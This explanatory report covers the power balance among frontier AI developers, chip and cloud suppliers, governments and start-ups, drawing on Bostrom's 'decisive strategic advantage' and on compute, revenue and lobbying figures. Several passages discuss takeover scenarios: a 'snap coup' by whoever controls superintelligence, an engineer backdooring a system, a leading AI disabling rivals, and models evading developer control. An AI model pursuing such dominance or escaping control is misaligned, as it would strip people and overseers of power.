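# Power differences between the developers of transformative AI and other actors, before and after the first system is built

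## The actors, the two periods and the idea of a decisive advantage

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They use chips and data centers that other firms often own, employ staff who can leave, and operate under laws that governments write. Many researchers expect that some later model will change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If one company or state builds such a model first, it might gain a lead that nobody else could undo, or its rivals might catch up within months. Which is more likely depends on who holds power over AI now and how much the first such model would increase its owner's share of that power.

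### Transformative AI

Researchers call a system of this kind transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the usual definition in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016): AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The entry *Transformative AI* on LessWrong, a forum for AI researchers and amateurs, contrasts this definition, which is based on effects, with two related terms defined by abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the brightest people in every field or, in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), even humanity's combined intelligence. Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than either. A system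 that did little except speed up science could be transformative without being general, and so could AI surveillance or autonomous weapons if they changed history enough.

Defining AI by its effects makes the definition vague. Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it far from obvious what it would take for an advance in AI to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

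### Who holds power over AI

Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American ones, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among their Chinese competitors. All of them need compute, which means both the chips and data centers that train and run AI and the amount of calculation these provide. Other firms supply much of it. Nvidia designs many of the chips, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centers. Google designs chips, rents out data centers and trains frontier models, so the categories overlap.

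Start-ups mostly build products on someone else's model, either paying for access or using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A few aim to build frontier systems themselves, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded with superintelligence as its only product. The American and Chinese governments matter most among governments because the frontier developers are based in their countries. Other governments have less leverage, though some host a firm on which the whole chip industry depends, and a bloc as large as the European Union can set terms for entering its market. The actors also include the developers' own staff, who can resign or take what they know to a rival, and the public, who vote and pay for subscriptions.

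These actors are unequal in different ways, so it helps to keep five kinds of power apart:

- The power to build: having the know-how, the trained models and the compute to make a frontier system. Frontier developers hold nearly all of it.
- The power to pay. Investors, large technology companies and rich states have it. Most start-ups and universities don't, at the scale that frontier training now takes.
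- The power to withhold inputs. A chip firm can decline to sell, a cloud firm can close an account, and a key engineer can quit.
- The power to compel by law or force, which belongs to states. An export ban on chips combines it with the power to withhold.
- The power to persuade: lobbying, expert advice, public campaigns, and the standing that comes from knowing more about the technology than the officials who regulate it.

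Nobody holds all five at present. The actors also don't divide neatly by country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, argues that talk of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began largely as fiction, and that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If he is right, the first builder is more likely to be a company worried about its competitors than a state worried about a rival state.

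### Before and after the first system

Before anyone has transformative AI, governments and developers need each other. A government can tax, regulate or even seize a developer, but it can't get a frontier model just by ordering one, because the people who know how to train it don't work for the government. Developers have that knowledge and the machines, and can threaten to move or to withhold their help, but they have no police or army. Both also need many ordinary people to staff offices, pay taxes and, if necessary, fight.

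Once the system exists, it might supply what only states and large populations could supply before. Amadori and colleagues summarize the economic side of this, which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the "intelligence curse". Drago and Laine take the idea from the resource curse, the hypothesis that rulers who live on oil or minerals have less reason to educate their people or grant them freedoms. If owners of capital could rent AI workers for everything, they would depend on human workers as little as an oil state depends on its citizens, and the population would lose the leverage that came from being needed. On the political side, Amadori and colleagues write that whoever controls a superintelligent system could subvert existing political or military authority in a "snap coup", and that one engineer might be able to take control of the system by planting a backdoor.

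This need not favor the firm that built the system. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war. In effect, he predicted that the balance of force in the first period would carry over into the second, though he said a rapid and unexpected jump in capability would change this.

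### One project or the whole economy

The question of whether such a jump could happen dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that it could. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far outdid every human at intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in the 1990s, according to the blogger pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*.

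In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how Good's loop would change the balance between one project and everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could improve itself fast enough to outrun the rest of the world. Hanson expected the effort to stay spread over many actors who trade and borrow from one another, so that the whole economy would speed up together. He also asked why the argument doesn't apply to other tools that help make better tools, such as the self-improving set of computer tools that the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed decades earlier. Grace illustrates the difficulty in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). If Google makes its search 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, it saves 0.05% of their working time, and its next improvement comes only that much sooner. The feedback stays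 tiny until the product does most of its developers' work.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its present vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are great enough "to achieve complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. RAND has a narrower term, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

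A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, this body can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He argued that it could end arms races, but that if it turned bad, nothing outside it could put things right. A badly run state, by contrast, loses people to its neighbors and may be overtaken by them.

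The leader is the actor with the most capable AI. According to Bostrom, whether it gets a decisive strategic advantage over its followers depends on how its lead compares with the length of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition takes minutes or days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. For transitions of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

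To reason about the speed, Bostrom uses a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Bostrom calls the point at which the system starts to supply most of it the crossover. This is the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and each improvement speeds up the next. If recalcitrance stays at a constant *k* and all the effort comes from the system, its intelligence *I* grows exponentially, as d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence, and people keep adding a constant effort *c*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. Under this second equation, if outside effort alone would double the system's capability every 18 months,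 capability doubles within 7.5 months of the crossover and rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom offered both equations as illustrations and acknowledged that nobody knows how recalcitrance would behave.

Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies from the Cold War to gauge the size of the lead. The gap between the first and second country to master a technology was about 49 months for the fission bomb and one month for putting a person into space. The longest of the six gaps was 60 months, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Diffusion, the spread of a technology by copying, theft, sale, publication or movement of staff, keeps such gaps short, and developers can influence it. Bostrom (2017) suggested in a talk that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers keep their work secret and a few months ahead if they are very open; with complete openness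 the gap would be zero.

A lead shorter than the transition can still be enough for a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's example the transition takes a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A leader that starts six months ahead finishes in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. For the three months in between, the leader's system is vastly superior, and the leader can choose to disable the follower's.

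The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the acceleration after the crossover. Grace set out Bostrom's case for a fast transition in ten steps and did not find it convincing. Grace thinks the weakest step is the assumption that growth will already be explosive before the crossover or that the crossover lies close to human level. A promising project will surely attract more people and money, but that doesn't mean it will come to rival the whole world as a source of its own improvements.

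An actor that could dominate does not always do so. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's retelling of part of Bostrom's book, notes that the mathematician John von Neumann advocated a preventive war on the Soviet Union. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, which would have put an international agency in charge of nuclear weapons, but Stalin rejected it. Bostrom thinks an AI system in the same position would hold back less, because it might accept gambles that a state would refuse and would have no internal factions to fear.

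### The positions today

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to Washington's attention in 2024 with the essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he compares a lead of one to three years with the advantage of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War, which destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. The comparison shows that a modest technical edge can matter greatly on a battlefield, but the coalition's advantage fell well short of Bostrom's definition. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its government survived the war.

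Amadori and colleagues sort current opinion into three doctrines. Aschenbrenner is a clear example of the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. AI that does AI research would widen the gap between the leader and everyone else, and the leader would then use its AI to develop and operate weapons that rivals can't counter. This assumes the builders can keep the system under control. Yudkowsky represents the extinction doctrine, whose adherents accept most of this forecast but reject that assumption, so they expect the first builder to lose along with everyone else. Adherents of the replacement doctrine, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, expect AI to take over many human tasks while states and markets carry on. Some of them foresee mass unemployment and great concentrations of wealth, but none expect one actor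 to prevail over all others.

Many people don't fit neatly into one doctrine. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage", which belongs to the first doctrine. The same essay describes a world of cured diseases and recognizable governments, which belongs to the third, and Amodei has also put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. A bigger gap is that the scheme has no obvious place for someone who, like Hanson, thinks AI could transform everything but doubts that any single project will pull far ahead of the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, replies in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even gradual progress could leave one project far enough ahead. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence,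 and at the AI company Conjecture, and they end by calling for international limits.

Some of the people who take the possibility of a runaway lead most seriously now want to prevent anyone from gaining one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and five co-writers published a plan in July 2026 to slow AI research, force developers to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The plan would stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

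### What "first" means

There may be no single moment when the first transformative system arrives, because AI takes over work gradually. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* therefore measures the transition from when AI could readily automate 20% of a set of tasks to when it could automate all of them. For the tasks of AI research and development, it estimates about a 10% chance that this takes less than one year, a 30% chance that it takes less than three and a 70% chance that it takes less than ten.

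A lead of a given number of months produces a larger gap in capability when the transition is shorter. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress is steady and the leader is six months ahead. If the transition lasts ten years, the leader can automate about 4% more of the tasks than its follower, a difference that would be hard even to measure. If it lasts one year, the difference is 40%.

The ranking of the actors may also depend on which test of power is used. One developer may have the best model for research while another has the compute to run ten times as many copies. A state may deploy a slightly weaker system in its army while the leading actor is still testing its own.

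## Who holds the chips, money, staff and models

The ranking of AI companies depends on the measure. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, OpenAI probably used the most compute of any frontier developer at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue. None of the three manufactures its own chips.

### Compute

Researchers add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing. It was 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *America's Stunning AI Advantage*,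 a summary of the same data in an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter, and three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designs itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than the others do.

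The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train frontier models on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
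| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together these developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, little more than a third of the world total of 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives. If Google holds a quarter of that total, it has around 4.3 million, and DeepMind was using well under half of them. Google could then more than double DeepMind's compute without buying a chip, by taking capacity from its cloud customers and other products. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they would have to find someone to sell them more compute.

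China's largest AI data centers are much smaller than America's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, which belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings can draw, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably fill them. They estimate that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and the top of it would be about 12% of Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

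Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei's output is limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs close to its processor, because American export controls make this memory hard to buy. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

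American and Chinese released models differ far less than the two countries' compute does. The website *US vs China*, which draws on Stanford's index, puts the American lead in model performance at 2.7 percentage points in early 2026. A country can apparently train a nearly equal model with a fraction of the compute, but it can't run as many copies, which would matter more if AI took over most work.

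### What governments own

Public bodies once ran most AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, finds that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. Countries once prominent in public supercomputing now play a marginal role. The dataset covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact shares.

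The Chinese government plays a larger role than the US government in deciding where data centers go. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) describes a national program that aimed for 300 exaflops of computing capacity in 2025. It counts 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 other large data centers in 2023, so the target measures the country's total capacity rather than what the government owns.

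Public research budgets are small compared with what developers spend. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation had about $9 billion for basic research in nearly every field of science. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. A government could outspend any developer, but it would need more than its ordinary science budget.

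### Money

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings give the most detailed view of a frontier developer's finances. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of the commitments is due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and about half of the total is due before December 2030, according to The Tribune.

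Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion, the most in history, and left the company with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That covers roughly a quarter of its $895 billion in compute commitments, and the rest has to come from future revenue or borrowing. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to keep paying its suppliers even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. The commitments reserve a large amount of compute for the company, but they also mean that a slump in demand could hurt it badly.

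OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of that month, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The big technology companies have more money than either. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites a forecast that the five largest American technology companies will invest $660 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025. Google alone planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

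Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *US vs China*. These figures overstate the American lead in funding because they leave out state money.

### Staff

Frontier developers employ few people relative to their revenue. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and took in more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. Seven former OpenAI staff founded the company and used their knowledge to build a rival that overtook OpenAI in under six years, but they needed tens of billions of dollars from investors to do it.

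About 2,800 Anthropic employees may each hold at least $1 million in vested equity, according to an outside estimate in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. People that rich can afford to quit on principle or start a competitor, though they also lose money if a public quarrel lowers the share price. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that Anthropic set up to keep it to its mission.

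The staff's leverage may not last. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, Financial Express reports. Engineers still decide what to build and check the results, so Anthropic could not necessarily do without 90% of them. But a walkout by people who mainly write code would disrupt the company less than it would have two years ago.

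### Who can cut off whom

Every frontier system depends on a chain of suppliers, with very few companies at its start. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML doesn't ship these machines to China. Without them, China's main chip foundry, SMIC, gets far fewer working chips from each wafer. Heffernan cites an estimate that 26% of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90% at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

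TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, including Nvidia's and Google's. If it stopped deliveries, nobody else could replace them soon. Even without stopping deliveries, TSMC affects which developers can grow by choosing which orders to fill first when it can't meet demand, which Anthropic says has happened at times. A war over Taiwan would cut off both American and Chinese buyers. China would probably suffer more, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

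Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, so it can leave most buyers short of chips by selling to someone else. Google and Amazon depend on Nvidia less because they also design their own. These two companies and Microsoft control access to data centers, and together they held 74% of the global cloud market in 2023, according to the OECD.

### Cloud firms as partners and rivals

Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. They rent compute to Anthropic, own part of it, sell its models through their cloud services for a fee, and develop models that compete with Claude. Sales through those cloud services brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud firms can see Anthropic's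 prices and could promote their own models instead.

Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google about $121 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. Anthropic says moving its work elsewhere would be slow and costly. Mint reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google about 13%. Both therefore have a reason not to ruin Anthropic, and they would also lose a very large customer if they cut it off. A cloud firm is more likely to use its position to bargain over fees, or over who gets new chips first, than to close the account.

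Microsoft has threatened to use its power as a buyer. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said the goal was to reduce and eventually end Microsoft's payments to the company, according to R&D World. Microsoft has also put more than $100 billion into its alliance with OpenAI, so it has another supplier.

Anthropic protects itself by buying compute from many suppliers, some of them direct competitors. It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on compute from SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI built to train its own models. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). These would make it less dependent on the cloud firms but not on the chip makers.

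Start-ups are at the end of the supply chain. A developer can raise the prices they pay, copy their products or refuse them its best model. Anthropic has limited its Mythos models to selected companies on cybersecurity grounds, and the OECD warns that such arrangements can give the chosen companies an undue advantage. A start-up can protect itself by using an open-weight model, which the developer can't take back once others have downloaded it, but it still needs chips to run the model.

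### What $1 billion buys

Suppose a start-up raises $1 billion and spends all of it on renting compute for one year. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the price. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies that the 2025 budget was about $16.7 billion. OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over 2025, an average of about 1.06 million if the growth was steady.

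$16.7 billion / 1.06 million ≈ $15,700 per H100-equivalent per year, or about $1.80 an hour

At this price the start-up gets about 64,000 H100-equivalents for the year. If OpenAI's fleet grew exponentially, its average size was nearer 900,000 and the price was nearer $18,500 per H100-equivalent, so the start-up gets about 54,000. Either way, it has 3 to 4% of what OpenAI was running at the end of 2025, and less than Huawei has at Horinger. In 2026, OpenAI will spend an amount equal to the start-up's budget about once a week.

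Newer chips may have lowered the price of compute since 2025, but a small buyer would probably pay more than OpenAI does. Even Anthropic says that compute on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, and a start-up with only a year's funding can't sign multi-year contracts.

The start-up could still do useful work. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. With about a thirtieth of that compute, the start-up could manage perhaps one to three. Good ideas can also replace some compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model, matches Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger, on several benchmarks because its developers chose their training data more carefully. But a leader can use the same method with thirty times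 the start-up's compute.

### Internal and released models

A developer can use a new model in its own work before releasing it to customers, and may never release some models. The gap between its best internal model and its best released one is part of the developer's lead, and outsiders can't measure that gap well.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of it went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44%. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown of the larger share, so outsiders can't tell how much went to training the next model and how much to running an unreleased one.

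Even a full breakdown of a developer's resources would not show its results, because an expensive training run can fail. Researchers can test a released model, but they need the developer's permission to test an internal one. The developer also has conflicting motives, since it may want investors to think it is far ahead and regulators to think it isn't. Its staff can have an advantage over outside users of the same model if they run more copies of it for longer. Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds the compute it has, so customers would have paid to use any chip it keeps for research.

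This matters most if AI does AI research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or having its models improve their successors, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Such models could widen a developer's lead before they are released. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They could narrow the gap in knowledge between the company and outsiders if they see the newest models and can publish what they find.

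### Is the market competitive?

The OECD finds that the market for AI models has been lively. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price grew from two to eight in three years, and a typical model stayed among the best for its price for only a few months.

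Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a price war with Chinese competitors.

But a cheap model of middling quality can be the best at its price, so being one of the eight developers doesn't make a company a contender to build transformative AI first. The measure also covers only models that customers can buy. Prices have fallen per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge, but AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the cost of completing a task may have risen.

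The OECD is more worried about the rest of the supply chain. Chips and cloud services need investments that newcomers can't match, and large technology companies can bundle AI with products that people already use. The markets for search engines and social media also became concentrated over time. If that happens again, the 47 developers may compete with each other while a few suppliers collect much of the profit and decide which developers can grow.

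Changes in which developer leads are the best evidence that being ahead has not so far been enough to stay ahead. But those changes happened while people still did most of the research, and the OECD lists self-improving AI among the forces that could make a lead last.

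## How developers, start-ups and outsiders try to influence AI development

A frontier developer has bargaining power because other companies want its models and legislators want its experts' advice. A start-up usually needs a customer, an investor or a legal exemption before it can do much. Employees can resign, and both they and outside critics can speak out or sign a statement, but someone with more power has to act on what they say before anything changes.

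### Building at the frontier

Anthropic develops a technology that it thinks could be among the most dangerous in history. Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security, quotes the company calling this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

Anthropic's bet succeeds only if its presence changes what other developers do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the intended mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that competitors can adopt, and risk analyses that help outsiders judge the whole industry. It also competes for staff. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have,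 those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is plausible, since frontier developers employ few people and compete hard for the best of them. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the method probably works best for practices that a rival can easily copy. Losing a few recruits might lead OpenAI to publish more test results, but it would be unlikely to make the company give up six months of progress.

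Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more power to get others to follow it, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

### Deciding who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws in software by itself and chain them into an attack. Only members of a program called Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the launch partners. According to ITPro's *Project Glasswing*, another 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

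Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of these partners' software could be catastrophic. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

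These criteria are sensible, but a private company chose and applied them. In effect, Anthropic decided which power, water and healthcare organizations could look for flaws in their systems first. The first group included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of Anthropic's compute and sell its models. They run so much of the world's software that any reasonable selection would have included them, so their inclusion isn't evidence of favoritism, but it shows how easily a developer could use its power to withhold a model to reward its partners.

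This power lasts only as long as the developer's lead. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might be released without safeguards against misuse. By September, Anthropic was offering one model in two versions, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5.1, which declined high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passed them to another model. Claude Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards, was available only to organizations Anthropic had vetted.

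### Drafting the law

On October 16, 2026, Politico revealed a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine each large developer and its models. The developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model.

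Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would let a federal agency stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws, including California's.

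Most of the criticism came from people who wanted stricter rules. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would only have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer, not the harm to the public if a dangerous model stayed in use. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law, pointed to Anthropic's promise in June that it would accept a federal law replacing state laws only if that law was at least as strong as the company's own proposals (Infobae, *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA*, 2026).

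Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical of Anthropic's draft bill. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. Bullock still judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, mainly because Anthropic's draft gave officials little power to write further rules or order an emergency shutdown. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit these powers, since a president could abuse them against a company he disliked.

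Anthropic had reason to worry about that. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Mowshowitz reads the draft less charitably, and thinks Anthropic was more afraid of rules for itself than concerned that the government could enforce rules on everyone. Either motive would lead to much the same text, so the draft alone isn't enough to tell which one Anthropic had.

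Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied two days after the leak. He promised to narrow the override of state laws and said it was probably time to revisit the 50-death threshold. He defended requiring a judge, arguing that blocking a model is drastic enough to need a check against abuse, but agreed that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino also explains in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company wrote the draft because federal policymakers wanted to know what its proposals would look like as a bill.

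Much of a developer's influence on legislation comes from that request, because legislators have to start from some text and developers know the subject better than they do. So far this has not produced a federal AI law, but developers can also influence legislation by objecting to it. In October, sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that three senators, including the majority leader, John Thune, had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026).

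Developers don't lobby as a bloc. Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators to check for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### Asking the state to hold back foreign rivals

A developer can't stop a Chinese competitor from buying chips, but the US government can make it much harder. In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, which describes two scenarios, to persuade the government to do more. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028 and the lead is growing. When an American developer achieves a breakthrough that year, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for something similar. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them because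 its companies and army adopt them faster.

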